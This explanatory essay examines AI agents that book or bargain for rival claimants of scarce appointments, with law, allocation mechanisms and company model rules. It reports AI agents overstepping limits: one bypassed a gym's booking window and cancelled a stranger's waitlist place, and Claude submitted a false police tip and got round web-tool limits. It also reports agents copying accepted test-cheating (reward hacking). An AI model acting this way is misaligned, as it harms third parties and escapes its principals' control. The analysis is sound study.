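# AI agents advocating for different people who compete for scarce resources

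## What changes when agents' principals want the same thing

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, for example by searching, booking or negotiating. Such agents already book medical visits. Their role becomes difficult when they seek something that only one of several people can have, such as a donor organ, a ventilator or the last free hour in a specialist's week. Agency law, the ethics of professional roles and the economics of allocation bear on how an agent should behave in these cases and when it should leave the decision to somebody else.

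Suppose a neurology clinic has one appointment left this month, and the next opening is eleven weeks away. Ana, who has had headaches since the spring, and Ben, who has numbness in one hand, have each told their agent to get the earliest visit it can. On the same morning, both agents find this month's appointment.

Ana is her agent's principal, the person or body an agent acts for. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses "principal" in nearly the same way. Ana and Ben are rival claimants, people who want the same resource when there is not enough for all of them. The clinic is the allocator, meaning the person, committee or program that decides who gets the resource. It decides by a mechanism, a fixed rule that turns reports into an allocation. The faster agent wins if the reports are time-stamped requests,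 but the sicker patient should win if they are referral letters.

When Ana is the only patient looking for an appointment, a better agent helps her without hurting anyone else. Once Ben wants the same appointment, whatever raises Ana's chance of getting it lowers Ben's by the same amount. Developers have mostly not designed for this. Chen and colleagues point out that standard chat templates have a single "user" role for human input, and that training then optimises the response to that user. Ben is represented in such a design, if at all, only by a slot that is no longer available.

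The same company may well run both agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal article, raises this case and the broader question of what an agent should do when one user's interests conflict with another's. Lawyers and trustees also serve several principals, and the article mentions getting every principal's consent as one way to handle such conflicts. Consent helps when the worry is a secret conflict of interest, but it helps Ana and Ben less, because they would still be competing for one appointment even if both consented to everything.

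### Five kinds of help

Ana's agent might find a Thursday opening at a hospital across town that she would never have come across. If she takes it, Ben gets the clinic's appointment and both see a neurologist this month, so the agent's help has added value overall. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, think dealings between agents could make good matches much cheaper to find and complete, which would benefit both parties. But there is no overall gain if Ana's agent reloads the clinic's calendar every second to catch a cancellation before Ben's agent does, because somebody would have taken that appointment anyway.

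Supplying accurate facts adds value when the mechanism uses them. Suppose Ana's records show that she has begun to lose vision on one side, but the referral letter leaves this out. Telling the clinic will improve its decision if it sorts patients by urgency, but won't change the decision if it serves whoever asks first. Even when the clinic sorts by urgency, if Ana has an agent that finds every relevant record and Ben has no agent, the clinic will know much more about Ana than about Ben, even if everything it reads is true.

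Argument is harder to classify. Ana's agent might point out that the clinic's own guidelines treat vision loss as urgent and that the receptionist has applied the wrong category, in which case the allocator learns something. But the agent might also just make a more moving case than Ben's agent does, so that Ana gets the appointment without anyone having learned anything.

Two agents can also bargain. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One yields in return for a payment in virtual currency, which it then spends on a request that matters more to its user. Both users can benefit because one cared more about the booking than the other. This probably doesn't carry over to a neurologist's calendar, since a patient may yield because they are short of money, even if they need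 the appointment just as much. Stocker and Lehr also warn of "deadweight investments in bargaining position", spending that strengthens one side against the other and produces nothing. They ask whether better bots will set off an arms race that favours people with more resources.

Finally, an agent can manipulate, which means improving its principal's chances by making false reports, withholding information or breaking the allocator's rules. It might invent a symptom, hold three slots under three names, or fail to mention that Ana already has a visit booked elsewhere. At best this moves the appointment from one patient to another. Usually it also makes honest patients wait while the clinic checks information it could previously trust.

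*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) covers this subject more briefly. It gives examples of agents that compete for limited places in education or for tickets in high demand, which help their users and may disadvantage rivals. It concludes that the morality of the tool depends on whether the human ambitions behind it are in harmony or at odds. That test is too blunt for scarce appointments, because Ana's and Ben's ambitions are always at odds and neither has done anything wrong in wanting a doctor. Whether an agent is decent or bad here depends on the kind of help it gives.

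### Three positions

The first position is full loyalty within the law. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, conclude that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its principal except where its actions would break the law. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want agents that act exclusively in their users' interests. Both proposals reflect the idea of a fiduciary, someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies this idea to conversational agents, with the doctor's duty to the patient as a model.

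The main argument for this position is about trust. Ana gives her agent her medical history and cannot see how the agent uses it. If the agent may trade her interests against other considerations, she cannot tell whose considerations they are. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent that must buy a phonograph for under $500, finds two identical ones, and picks the more expensive one because its seller has pledged to help end animal cruelty. Even if the cause is good, the developer has spent the user's money on the developer's values. Defenders of partisan lawyers add a second argument, that the system as a whole reaches better decisions when each side has a committed advocate than when advocates hold back.

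Both arguments lose some force in the clinic. A phonograph buyer who saves money doesn't deprive another buyer of a phonograph, and the competing interests that worry these writers are nearly always those of the company running the agent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that agents devoted to their users do not address collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defines loyalty as a duty to act in the beneficiary's interests and not to subordinate them to one's own or a third party's. Lange applies this definition to what developers owe users, and leaves conflicts between users whom a developer cannot serve at once to later work. The lawyers' argument depends on having a judge and an advocate on the other side, but there is no judge when a calendar accepts the first request,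 and Ben may have no agent.

Exaggerating a headache to a receptionist may well be legal, so "within the law" may permit a good deal of manipulation. Riedl and Desai would limit this by asking that agents be honest and disclose whom they represent. In their example, a restaurant might refuse bots that book tables to resell them but still welcome an agent booking for an actual diner. Disclosing whom they represent would stop agents from booking three slots under three names, but it would not by itself reveal that Ana has already booked a visit elsewhere.

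On the second position, fairness to other people limits loyalty. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system's goals fit those of its operator, from social alignment, where they fit the goals of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. An agent that gets Ana the appointment by inventing a symptom is directly aligned but not socially aligned. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an agent as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at the expense of society, for instance by letting the user dominate others. Its definition also covers an agent that favours society at the user's expense.

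The best argument for a limit of this sort comes from the philosophy of professional roles. Arthur Applbaum's book *Ethics for Adversaries* examines the claim by lawyers, business people and officials that their jobs permit them to harm others in ways that would otherwise be wrong. According to Open Library's summary, Applbaum concludes that roles ordinarily cannot create a moral permission to do what morality otherwise prohibits. If Ana may not lie to the receptionist herself, she may not have an AI agent do it for her.

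That argument restricts the means an agent may use. It does not tell Ana's agent to step aside for Ben, since Ana herself may ask for the appointment without wronging anyone. A case for stepping aside requires a view about whose claim is stronger. Wintein and Heilmann's *How to be absolutely fair Part I* describes a tradition, following the philosopher John Broome, in which fairness means satisfying competing claims in proportion to their strength. An appointment can't be divided, but the stronger claim could get priority or a better chance in a draw. However, Ana's agent has Ana's file but not Ben's, so it would have to guess how ill he is. And if only some agents are considerate enough to step aside, the appointments go to the other agents' patients. In a case like this, the answer depends on what counts as disproportionate, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* leaves open how to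 measure that.

Tomašev and colleagues observe that fair outcomes among agents can come from a process outside the agents or from a dislike of inequality within them. The third position relies on an outside process. It holds that the agent should defer to the allocator, which means giving it accurate information, accepting its decision and using only the appeals it offers. The main reason is that the allocator can see both files. It can also apply one rule to everyone, so that others can't simply take advantage of Ana's restraint. Similar reasoning underlies plans for ventilator shortages that leave the choice to a triage officer who treats none of the patients.

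The moral basis for this position comes from *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a talk by Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel argues that people affected by an AI system are owed a justification for how it operates, and that people in a plural society disagree about values, so AI should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process. The argument is about alignment in general, and applying it to a booking desk requires the further claim that the clinic's rule is such a principle. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) discusses a more practical case, in which agents of well-resourced users keep taking the appointment slots, a pattern that someone studying agents one at a time may never see. It proposes a remedy on the platform's side, where the platform can cap what any user gets or set up a priority queue.

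### A rule under which loyalty and honesty agree

These positions are sometimes closer than they look, because the allocator's mechanism affects what a loyal agent has reason to do. Suppose the clinic now has three slots, on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, for Ana, Ben and a third patient, Carla. The clinic draws their names from a hat. The first patient's agent picks a slot, the second picks from the remaining two, and the third takes what is left. Economists call this mechanism random serial dictatorship.

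Each agent does best to ask for the remaining slot that its principal most wants. Its request cannot change its place in the order or what earlier agents have taken. The request only determines which slot its principal gets, so asking for any other slot would get the principal a worse one. A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences or facts. This mechanism asks only about preferences, and it is strategyproof for them.

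Many sensible-looking rules lack the property. Suppose all three patients value Monday at 10, Wednesday at 8 and Friday at 0, and their agents submit ranked lists before the clinic does anything. Under the random order, an honest list gives Ana a one-third chance of each slot, worth 6 on average. If her agent falsely puts Wednesday first, she gets Wednesday when she is drawn first or second and Friday when she is drawn third, which averages about 5.3. Suppose the clinic instead fills first choices, drawing lots when several patients name the same slot, before turning to second choices. Honest lists are again worth 6 on average to each patient. But if only Ana's agent puts Wednesday first, nobody competes with her for it, and she gets 8 for certain.

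| Clinic's rule | Ana's agent ranks Monday first (true) | Ana's agent ranks Wednesday first (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, then each picks | 6 | 5.3 |
| First choices first | 6 | 8 |

Under the second rule, the lie hurts Ben and Carla. They have to draw lots between Monday and Friday, worth 5 each, so each loses 1 and Ana gains 2. The total is 18 either way.

So an agent fully loyal to Ana has no reason to lie under the random order but does under the other rule, even though her wishes and rivals are the same in both cases. Under the random order, an agent that cares about fairness, or one that simply defers, would submit the same list as the loyal agent. A cleverer agent would also have no advantage over a simpler one, provided both know what their principals want.

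The example is simple partly because the clinic ignores how ill each patient is. If the clinic let the most urgent patient choose first, Ana's agent could rank the days honestly but invent a symptom, and get her 10 instead of 6. A cleverer picking order wouldn't remove that temptation, since every patient would like to count as urgent. The clinic would need to check patients' claims, for example against a test result or a doctor's signature.

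The rule also doesn't bind anyone who stays outside it. If Ana's agent can get Monday before the draw through a doctor who knows the family, Ana gets 10 and the other two draw for Wednesday and Friday, which are worth 4 each. Hospitals face a similar choice when they decide which patients to enter in a kidney exchange.

The allocator may also be unjust or mistaken. A lottery that gives a patient with a suspected tumour the same chance as one with a mild migraine is strategyproof, but it is a poor way to run a neurology clinic. Or a clinic that sorts by urgency may have lost Ben's referral letter. An agent that defers to the clinic can still resend the letter and use any appeal that exists. The case for full loyalty is hardest to answer when there is no appeal and deferring leaves Ben to wait eleven weeks because of someone else's error.

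## An AI agent that removed a stranger from a gym waitlist, and the written rules for such agents

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist. The agent was acting for a man identified only as Andrew, who had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use a web browser, email and other online services. His copy ran on Claude, Anthropic's model. When a class was full, the gym allocated places through a numbered waitlist.

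TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the agent to book a popular class because he found the job tedious. The agent soon told him that it had found a way to reserve places weeks ahead of the gym's normal booking window. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the first person on the list. It told Andrew that it had done this as a test, that "it actually went through", and that he was now third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back." According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Andrew later had the agent write to the software's provider about the flaw.

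The flaw itself was simple. The booking system did not check that a person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it.

| What Andrew asked | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| To book a popular class | Reserved classes beyond the normal booking window |
| Whether it could move him to the top of a waitlist | Cancelled the first person's place, then told him |
| To undo the cancellation | Told him that it could not |

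Andrew never asked the agent to cancel anyone's place. The agent chose that method and tried it on a real person. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, described the cancellation as something the user "didn't explicitly approve". Still, Andrew could not move from fourth to first on the waitlist unless three other people lost their places ahead of him, so his question concerned strangers from the start. He may have imagined that the agent would use a priority option or ask the front desk. He also knew by then that the agent had bypassed the booking window, and neither TechSpot nor Information Age reports that he objected.

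The cancellation did Andrew very little good. If one or two places had opened up before the class, they would have gone to the people second and third in line. If four or more had, Andrew would have got in anyway. He would have gained only if exactly three places had opened up, but the stranger would have lost out if even one had.

The story may not be accurate. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and Information Age says this made many readers doubt him. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told the magazine that nobody had specified which model was used, and that the latest models from leading companies usually reject such behaviour. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

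A later test makes the story more believable but doesn't confirm it. The security company Aikido built a mock booking site with similar weaknesses and ran OpenClaw on it with Opus 4.6. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), the agent got round the booking limit in nine runs out of ten, and in two instances it then cancelled another member's confirmed booking. Aikido had switched off the model's extended thinking, which may have affected the results. If those results are typical, the model breaks a booking rule much more often than it takes a particular person's place, though it sometimes does that too.

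### Who is legally responsible

In most jurisdictions the agent itself can't be liable, according to Solicitors Journal, because only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties or pay damages. The law must therefore attribute the agent's acts to somebody else, and the candidates here are Andrew, the makers of the agent and the supplier of the booking software. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio, who has no reported connection to the user, told Information Age that all three contributed, with the user's goal as the trigger, the AI's autonomy as the accelerant and the broken authorisation as the vulnerability.

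The case against Andrew depends on what he knew or should have expected. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly exploited such a flaw to get unauthorised access would commit a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that the question is more complex when an autonomous agent does it. Andrew's case would fall under Australian law. There, the law professor Jeannie Paterson argues that whoever deploys an agent can be responsible for foreseeable harm even without intending it, according to a summary in AInauten's *AI agents aren't legally responsible for any harm that they cause*. On that view, the agent's first message matters a good deal because it gave Andrew an example of an agent exploiting a flaw, which he had no particular reason to expect before. Paterson's argument is mainly about companies, as is the Australian law firm Mallesons' view that organisations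 will in many cases be liable for what their agents do. It is less clear how much foresight a court would expect of a private individual.

Developers also have duties. An article in Lawfare compares agents with ordinary products, whose makers must take care to prevent foreseeable harm. This comparison is harder to apply to OpenClaw because one party wrote the program and another trained the model. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, focuses more on the booking software, telling Information Age that the "real risk" was fragile infrastructure and that the AI only found the flaw faster than a human would.

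This uncertainty is a problem for the position that an agent should be fully loyal to its principal within the law. During the booking, Andrew's agent would have needed to work out whether it was illegal to cancel a stranger's place when Andrew had not asked for that and did not know about it. Lawyers have not settled that question, even with more time to consider it. An agent limited only by the law would often have to guess what the law allows.

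### Agents that don't stop

Two months after the gym case, which involved a hobbyist's setup, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described related behaviour in the company's own work. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

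The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming that it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October.

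Anthropic's instructions for that test barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. Andrew's instructions had the same kind of gap, since most people would not think to tell a booking assistant to leave other customers' reservations alone. Longer lists of prohibitions will help somewhat, but someone has to think of each item in advance.

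Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An earlier Anthropic review of more serious security incidents had found "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Persistence is especially risky when people compete for something scarce, because failure is then a normal outcome. If twelve people each send an agent to get the last place in a class, eleven of the agents should fail, and any that treat failure as an obstacle will look for a way around it.

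Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That restriction wouldn't be practical for a booking agent, which needs web access to do its job.

### How cheating spreads among teammates

Agents can also pick up rule-breaking from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One test in each problem contained a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

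Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

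Vaid favors the explanation that agents take acceptance as permission. The record may instead simply show agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat. Either explanation could apply to the gym, whose software accepted the cancellation much as Vaid's faulty test accepted bad code. An agent that thinks it may do whatever a system accepts will treat many actions as allowed when the system is badly built.

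Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest teammate gave a warning before the system had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the warning came after. If booking agents are similar, a gym would do better to block improper bookings at the start than to void them a week later.

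The models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in a study Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking probably depends on the setting.

But Vaid's agents were teammates, and each worked on a private copy of the problem, so the others lost nothing when one cheated. Rivalry could make agents more likely to copy each other's cheating, since a principal may lose the place if its agent holds back. It could also make them less likely to, because rivals don't usually show each other their methods and have a good reason to report each other to the allocator. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

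Rival agents could still learn from each other if the company that runs them keeps a shared memory of what has worked on each website. Vaid's evidence is mildly reassuring: agents that took over with only another agent's notes cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% if it had not. But those notes were about a different problem, whereas notes on getting round a gym's waitlist would be about the same waitlist the next customer wants to move up.

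### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave. Anthropic's is called a constitution, which it uses in training Claude, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. The companies revise these documents from time to time, and the passages discussed here come from the January 2026 constitution and the December 2025 Model Spec.

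Anthropic's constitution uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should follow, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude (operators) and users. Everyone else is a non-principal. Claude should care about non-principals' wellbeing but need not represent them. The constitution gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without arguing its case. Under the constitution, Claude should also behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within what the principal has authorised and not harming or deceiving third parties on the principal's behalf.

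OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around a chain of command that ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. People like the stranger at the gym are not part of that chain. They are covered by other rules, chiefly that the model must not take illegal actions, and by OpenAI's stated aim of preventing serious harm to users or others.

Only the constitution was written for the model that Andrew's agent ran on, but both texts are useful for assessing what the agent did.

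The agent began by booking classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Under the constitution, Claude should follow relevant standards and procedures, and report that it can't do a task rather than subvert a safeguard. It should also be slow to conclude that a boundary doesn't apply, though that is tempting when the software accepts the request. This seems to rule out the early bookings. The Model Spec is less clear. Under it, an agent should keep to an agreed scope and avoid side effects the user wouldn't want, but Andrew might have been delighted to have his classes booked months ahead. The remaining objection is the rule against illegal actions. A gym's booking window is not a law, but exploiting a flaw to get round it may still be illegal, depending on how a court reads the computer crime statutes.

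Andrew then asked whether it was possible to get to the top of the list. Under either text, the agent could have told him that the only way up was to remove other people, and stopped there. That would have answered his question completely and truthfully.

Instead the agent cancelled the first person's place, which goes against the constitution in several ways. The cancellation harmed a third party on the principal's behalf. Nobody had told the agent to do it, and Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for uninstructed actions. The agent also caused the harm directly, which the constitution treats as generally worse than helping someone else cause it. Finally, the agent could not reverse the cancellation, and the constitution advises pausing for human confirmation before potentially destructive actions.

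The Model Spec also counts against the cancellation as it happened. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files, which is a similar mistake, except that the files are the user's own. If Andrew had typed, "Cancel whoever is first," the cancellation would no longer be a side effect he hadn't approved. Only the rule against illegal actions and the aim of preventing serious harm could then protect the stranger, and losing a place in a gym class is hardly serious harm. Under Anthropic's constitution, an instruction from Andrew would lower the standard somewhat, but the injunction against harming third parties for a principal would still apply. Anthropic's text therefore protects the stranger better than OpenAI's when the user is the one who wants to cheat.

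Afterwards, the agent told Andrew what it had done, as both companies want their models to do when they make mistakes. Neither company's text has a specific rule about a model telling a person it has harmed. Both understandably discourage a model from contacting outsiders on its own initiative to report wrongdoing. The agent probably should have asked Andrew for permission to write to the gym, whose staff might have been able to put the stranger back on the waitlist. Andrew later messaged the software provider about the flaw. Information Age does not report that anyone restored the stranger's place.

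These texts provide less guidance when an agent competes without breaking any rule. Suppose Andrew's agent had watched the class around the clock and taken a free place two seconds after it appeared. Somebody else would have missed the class, just as the stranger may have. The constitution lists fairness among the many values that Claude should weigh, but it includes no method for deciding whose claim to a place is stronger, and it does not specify whether ordinary competition counts as harming a third party. If competition did count as harm, Claude could hardly book anything popular. The Model Spec leaves the matter largely to the user's instructions. Neither company has written a rule on when an agent should leave the decision to the allocator, though an allocator may set its own rule, such as requiring booking agents to register.

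The texts differ most on honesty towards outsiders. Suppose the gym lets members sell their places, and Andrew would pay up to $30 for one. His agent offers $15 and adds that he can't go any higher. Under the constitution this is a lie, and Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with. It may offer $15 without revealing the $30 limit. OpenAI's rule against lying applies to what the model tells its own principals. Deceiving third parties on a user's behalf matters if it amounts to using the model for harm, such as fraud, and a bluff about price probably doesn't.

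American lawyers have a rule somewhere between the two. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. The comment to the rule adds that, by the usual conventions of negotiation, statements about how a client values something or what settlement the client would accept ordinarily don't count as material fact. A lawyer could therefore say that Andrew won't pay more than $15 even if he would, but could not falsely tell the gym that he has a knee injury and needs this class for his recovery.

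Bluffing about price is a defensible convention when both sides expect it, as they might in a marketplace like Project Deal, where AI agents bargained on people's behalf. It has no obvious place in a message to an allocator. The gym is not haggling with Andrew, and if its staff believe a false story about his knee, the harm falls on another member who isn't in the conversation. Anthropic's stricter rule therefore suits scarce resources better, even if it sometimes costs Claude's users a few dollars in marketplaces.

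Written rules don't guarantee that agents will follow them. Anthropic published the constitution before the gym incident, and in Aikido's test Claude Opus 4.6 got around the booking limit nine times out of ten.

### One company's model on both sides

The discussion so far has assumed that the stranger had no agent, but the second and third people on Andrew's waitlist could also have been using Claude.

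The documents address a related problem, conflicts between a company's interests and its users'. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who uses instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share their revenue. Anthropic writes in the constitution that its own interests should get no special weight in how Claude informs, advises or helps people, apart from harms to the company from Claude's behaviour. OpenAI likewise doesn't want its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. These rules would stop a provider from selling the top of the waitlist to premium subscribers, if the sale worked through the model's advice. They don't cover how a provider should treat two users who both deserve its loyalty and want the same place.

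The constitution does discuss several users in one conversation. An operator may tell Claude how to prioritise them and what authority each one has. If the neurology clinic used Claude to handle bookings, and Ana and Ben both wrote to it, Claude would follow the clinic's rule, so the clinic would in effect still be the allocator. But when Ana and Ben each have a separate agent, no single operator sets the rules for both conversations, and each agent might be unaware of the other.

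A provider that does the best it can for its users as a group still needs a duty to everybody else, as Andrew's waitlist shows. Removing the first person moved the second, third and fourth people up one place each. If all three had used the same provider, its users would have gained three places in total, and the only loser would have been a stranger who wasn't a customer. A provider that added up its users' interests would therefore have had a reason to approve the cancellation, and that reason would have been stronger the more of the list it served, until it served the first person too.

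Treating each user separately is safer, but copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic observes in the constitution that the copies' choices are therefore highly correlated and their mistakes compound. If one copy discovers that it can cancel the first person's place, others may well discover it too. The second person's agent removes the first person, the third person's agent removes the second, and the order of the list soon depends on whose agent acted last. A provider deciding how its model should behave on a waitlist is choosing a rule for everyone on the list who uses it. Even a selfish customer would have little reason to want a model that cancels other people's places, since the same model is likely to be working for the person behind them.

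Lawyers have dealt with rival clients for much longer. Rule 1.7 of the Model Rules bars a lawyer from representing a client if that client's interests are directly adverse to another client's, or if there is a significant risk that duties to one will materially limit the work for the other. The lawyer may still represent both if they reasonably believe they can serve both well and each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. Consent is not enough when one client brings a claim against the other in the same court proceeding. Rule 1.10 extends most of these bars to every lawyer in the firm.

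In *Maling v. Finnegan, Henderson* (2015), the highest court of Massachusetts held that representing two clients who compete in the same field does not by itself break the rule on conflicts of interest. The case involved an inventor of screwless eyeglasses who had learned that his patent firm also represented a competitor with similar technology. The outcome would have been different if both clients had been seeking a patent on the same invention, or if the firm had held back one client's claims to protect the other's.

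One provider can serve two people who want gym classes in the same city without much worry, since they are like the two eyeglass makers. If both want the last place in the same class, they are closer to rivals for a single patent, and the lawyers' rule would require the provider to get consent from both or turn one away.

This part of the rule probably does not carry over. A client turned away by one law firm can usually find another, but only a few companies make the strongest models. If a provider served only the first patient to ask about a clinic, the next would have a worse agent or none, which would be less fair than serving both. Checking for conflicts is also harder. A law firm compares the names of clients and opponents before it takes a case, but an AI company would have to search its users' private requests to find out that Ana and Ben both want Thursday at nine. That search would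 give the company the combined knowledge that conflict rules are supposed to guard against, which it would not have if it kept the conversations separate.

Other parts of the rule apply better to AI agents. A lawyer may not use one client's secrets to help another, so a provider should not let Ben's agent learn from Ana's that she would accept a later date. A lawyer also may not secretly put less effort into a client's case, so Ana's agent should not withhold a relevant medical record because the same company also serves Ben. Ana could not tell if it did. Both requirements are easier to meet with separate copies of a model than with partners in one law firm, who share files and profits, as long as the company does not give the copies a shared memory.

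The ban on representing opposing clients in the same court proceeding also has a less obvious counterpart. It would be strange for a lawyer to argue a case and then judge it, but the clinic's booking desk may run on the same model as Ana's agent, while Ben's agent runs on a competitor's. This could matter even if nobody planned it. Ana's agent might write referral summaries in the form that the desk's model handles best, and Ben's would then come across as slightly worse for reasons unrelated to the numbness in his hand. The clinic could check for this by giving its desk the same patient's facts as written by different companies' agents and comparing the results.

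## Booking agents and scarce appointments

In October 2026 Zocdoc, an American company that patients use to find and book doctors, opened its platform to AI agents. Five months earlier, the British government had made it illegal to book a driving test for someone else. In both systems people choose from the open times, so the first to ask gets the slot, and automated traffic to both had grown several times over. Differences in how scarce the slots were and who was making money from them probably explain much of why the responses were opposite.

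### Zocdoc lets agents in

*Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that an agent must register with Zocdoc to get access and must have the patient's consent before it books or cancels an appointment. Registration lets Zocdoc identify the agent behind each request and cut off any that misbehave. Consent protects patients from bookings they never wanted. If the software enforces the consent rule, it also prevents the problem at the gym, where an agent could cancel a stranger's place. But neither rule affects who gets the last slot, so if Ana and Ben both have registered agents and have both consented, the faster agent still books it.

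Zocdoc (2026) presented the decision as opening its doors while others put up walls. Hughes reports the company's figure that traffic from AI agents had grown nearly 30-fold since July. Zocdoc's founder and chief executive, Kharraz (2026), writes in *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that this traffic had doubled about every ten days since early September. The two figures are consistent if traffic grew little before September, since five doublings make a 32-fold rise. However, growth this fast usually starts from a low base, and traffic is a poor measure of bookings because an agent may check a calendar many times for each appointment it books.

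By early December, patients could also book Zocdoc appointments through Muse, an AI product from Meta, and choose from more than 200,000 doctors and other providers, according to *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse* (Pennic, 2026).

Doctors pay Zocdoc a fee when it brings them a new patient, and Zocdoc tells them that the standard fees apply when patients find them through its integration with Google's Gemini app. Kharraz writes that eligible agent partners can earn revenue too, and considers everyone's incentives aligned. They mostly are when the aim is to fill an empty calendar, but less so for Ana if the company behind her agent earns money from a Zocdoc booking and nothing from telling her about a hospital that isn't on the platform. Zocdoc also presumably earns the same fee whether Ana or Ben gets the appointment, so it has no financial reason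 to find out which of them is sicker.

This may not matter much for most of Zocdoc's bookings, because doctors who pay for new patients usually have room for them. A neurologist with an eleven-week wait doesn't need to pay for more, so Zocdoc's experience is a weak guide to what would happen if a clinic like Ana's let agents book appointments.

Many health systems will soon have to decide how to respond to patients' AI booking agents. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, thinks these agents are coming and that health systems must either block them or build their own. Zocdoc has taken a third option, admitting outside agents on certain conditions.

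Amazon already sells something close to what a health system would build. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes software that answers a clinic's phone, books visits outside office hours and passes urgent concerns to staff. Patients could use it just as easily without an agent of their own. But it works for the clinic, so Ana could not count on it to tell her about an open appointment elsewhere. Blocking agents would reserve the clinic's calendar for people who book by hand, but only if the clinic could tell people from agents. Britain's experience with driving tests suggests this is hard.

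### Bots and resellers in Britain's driving-test system

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests in England, Scotland and Wales, estimates that it could not provide 1.1 million tests because of the pandemic. Demand then grew. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, put the average wait at 22 weeks in September 2025, up from just over five in February 2020 (*Investigation into car driving test waiting times*, 2025). Learners could book at most 24 weeks ahead, and the wait had reached that limit at 70% of permanent test centres.

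The official fee for a weekday driving test was £62, but some learners paid up to £500 through third parties. In a DVSA call for evidence, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered a question about resellers said they had used one. The share among all learners may be lower, since people with a grievance are more likely to respond.

The auditors describe two kinds of business. Cancellation checkers use bots to look for a free slot for a particular learner, who pays a fee or a subscription. Resellers book slots using learners' licence numbers, then find buyers. A buyer books any available test, however distant, and the reseller swaps it for the better slot it holds.

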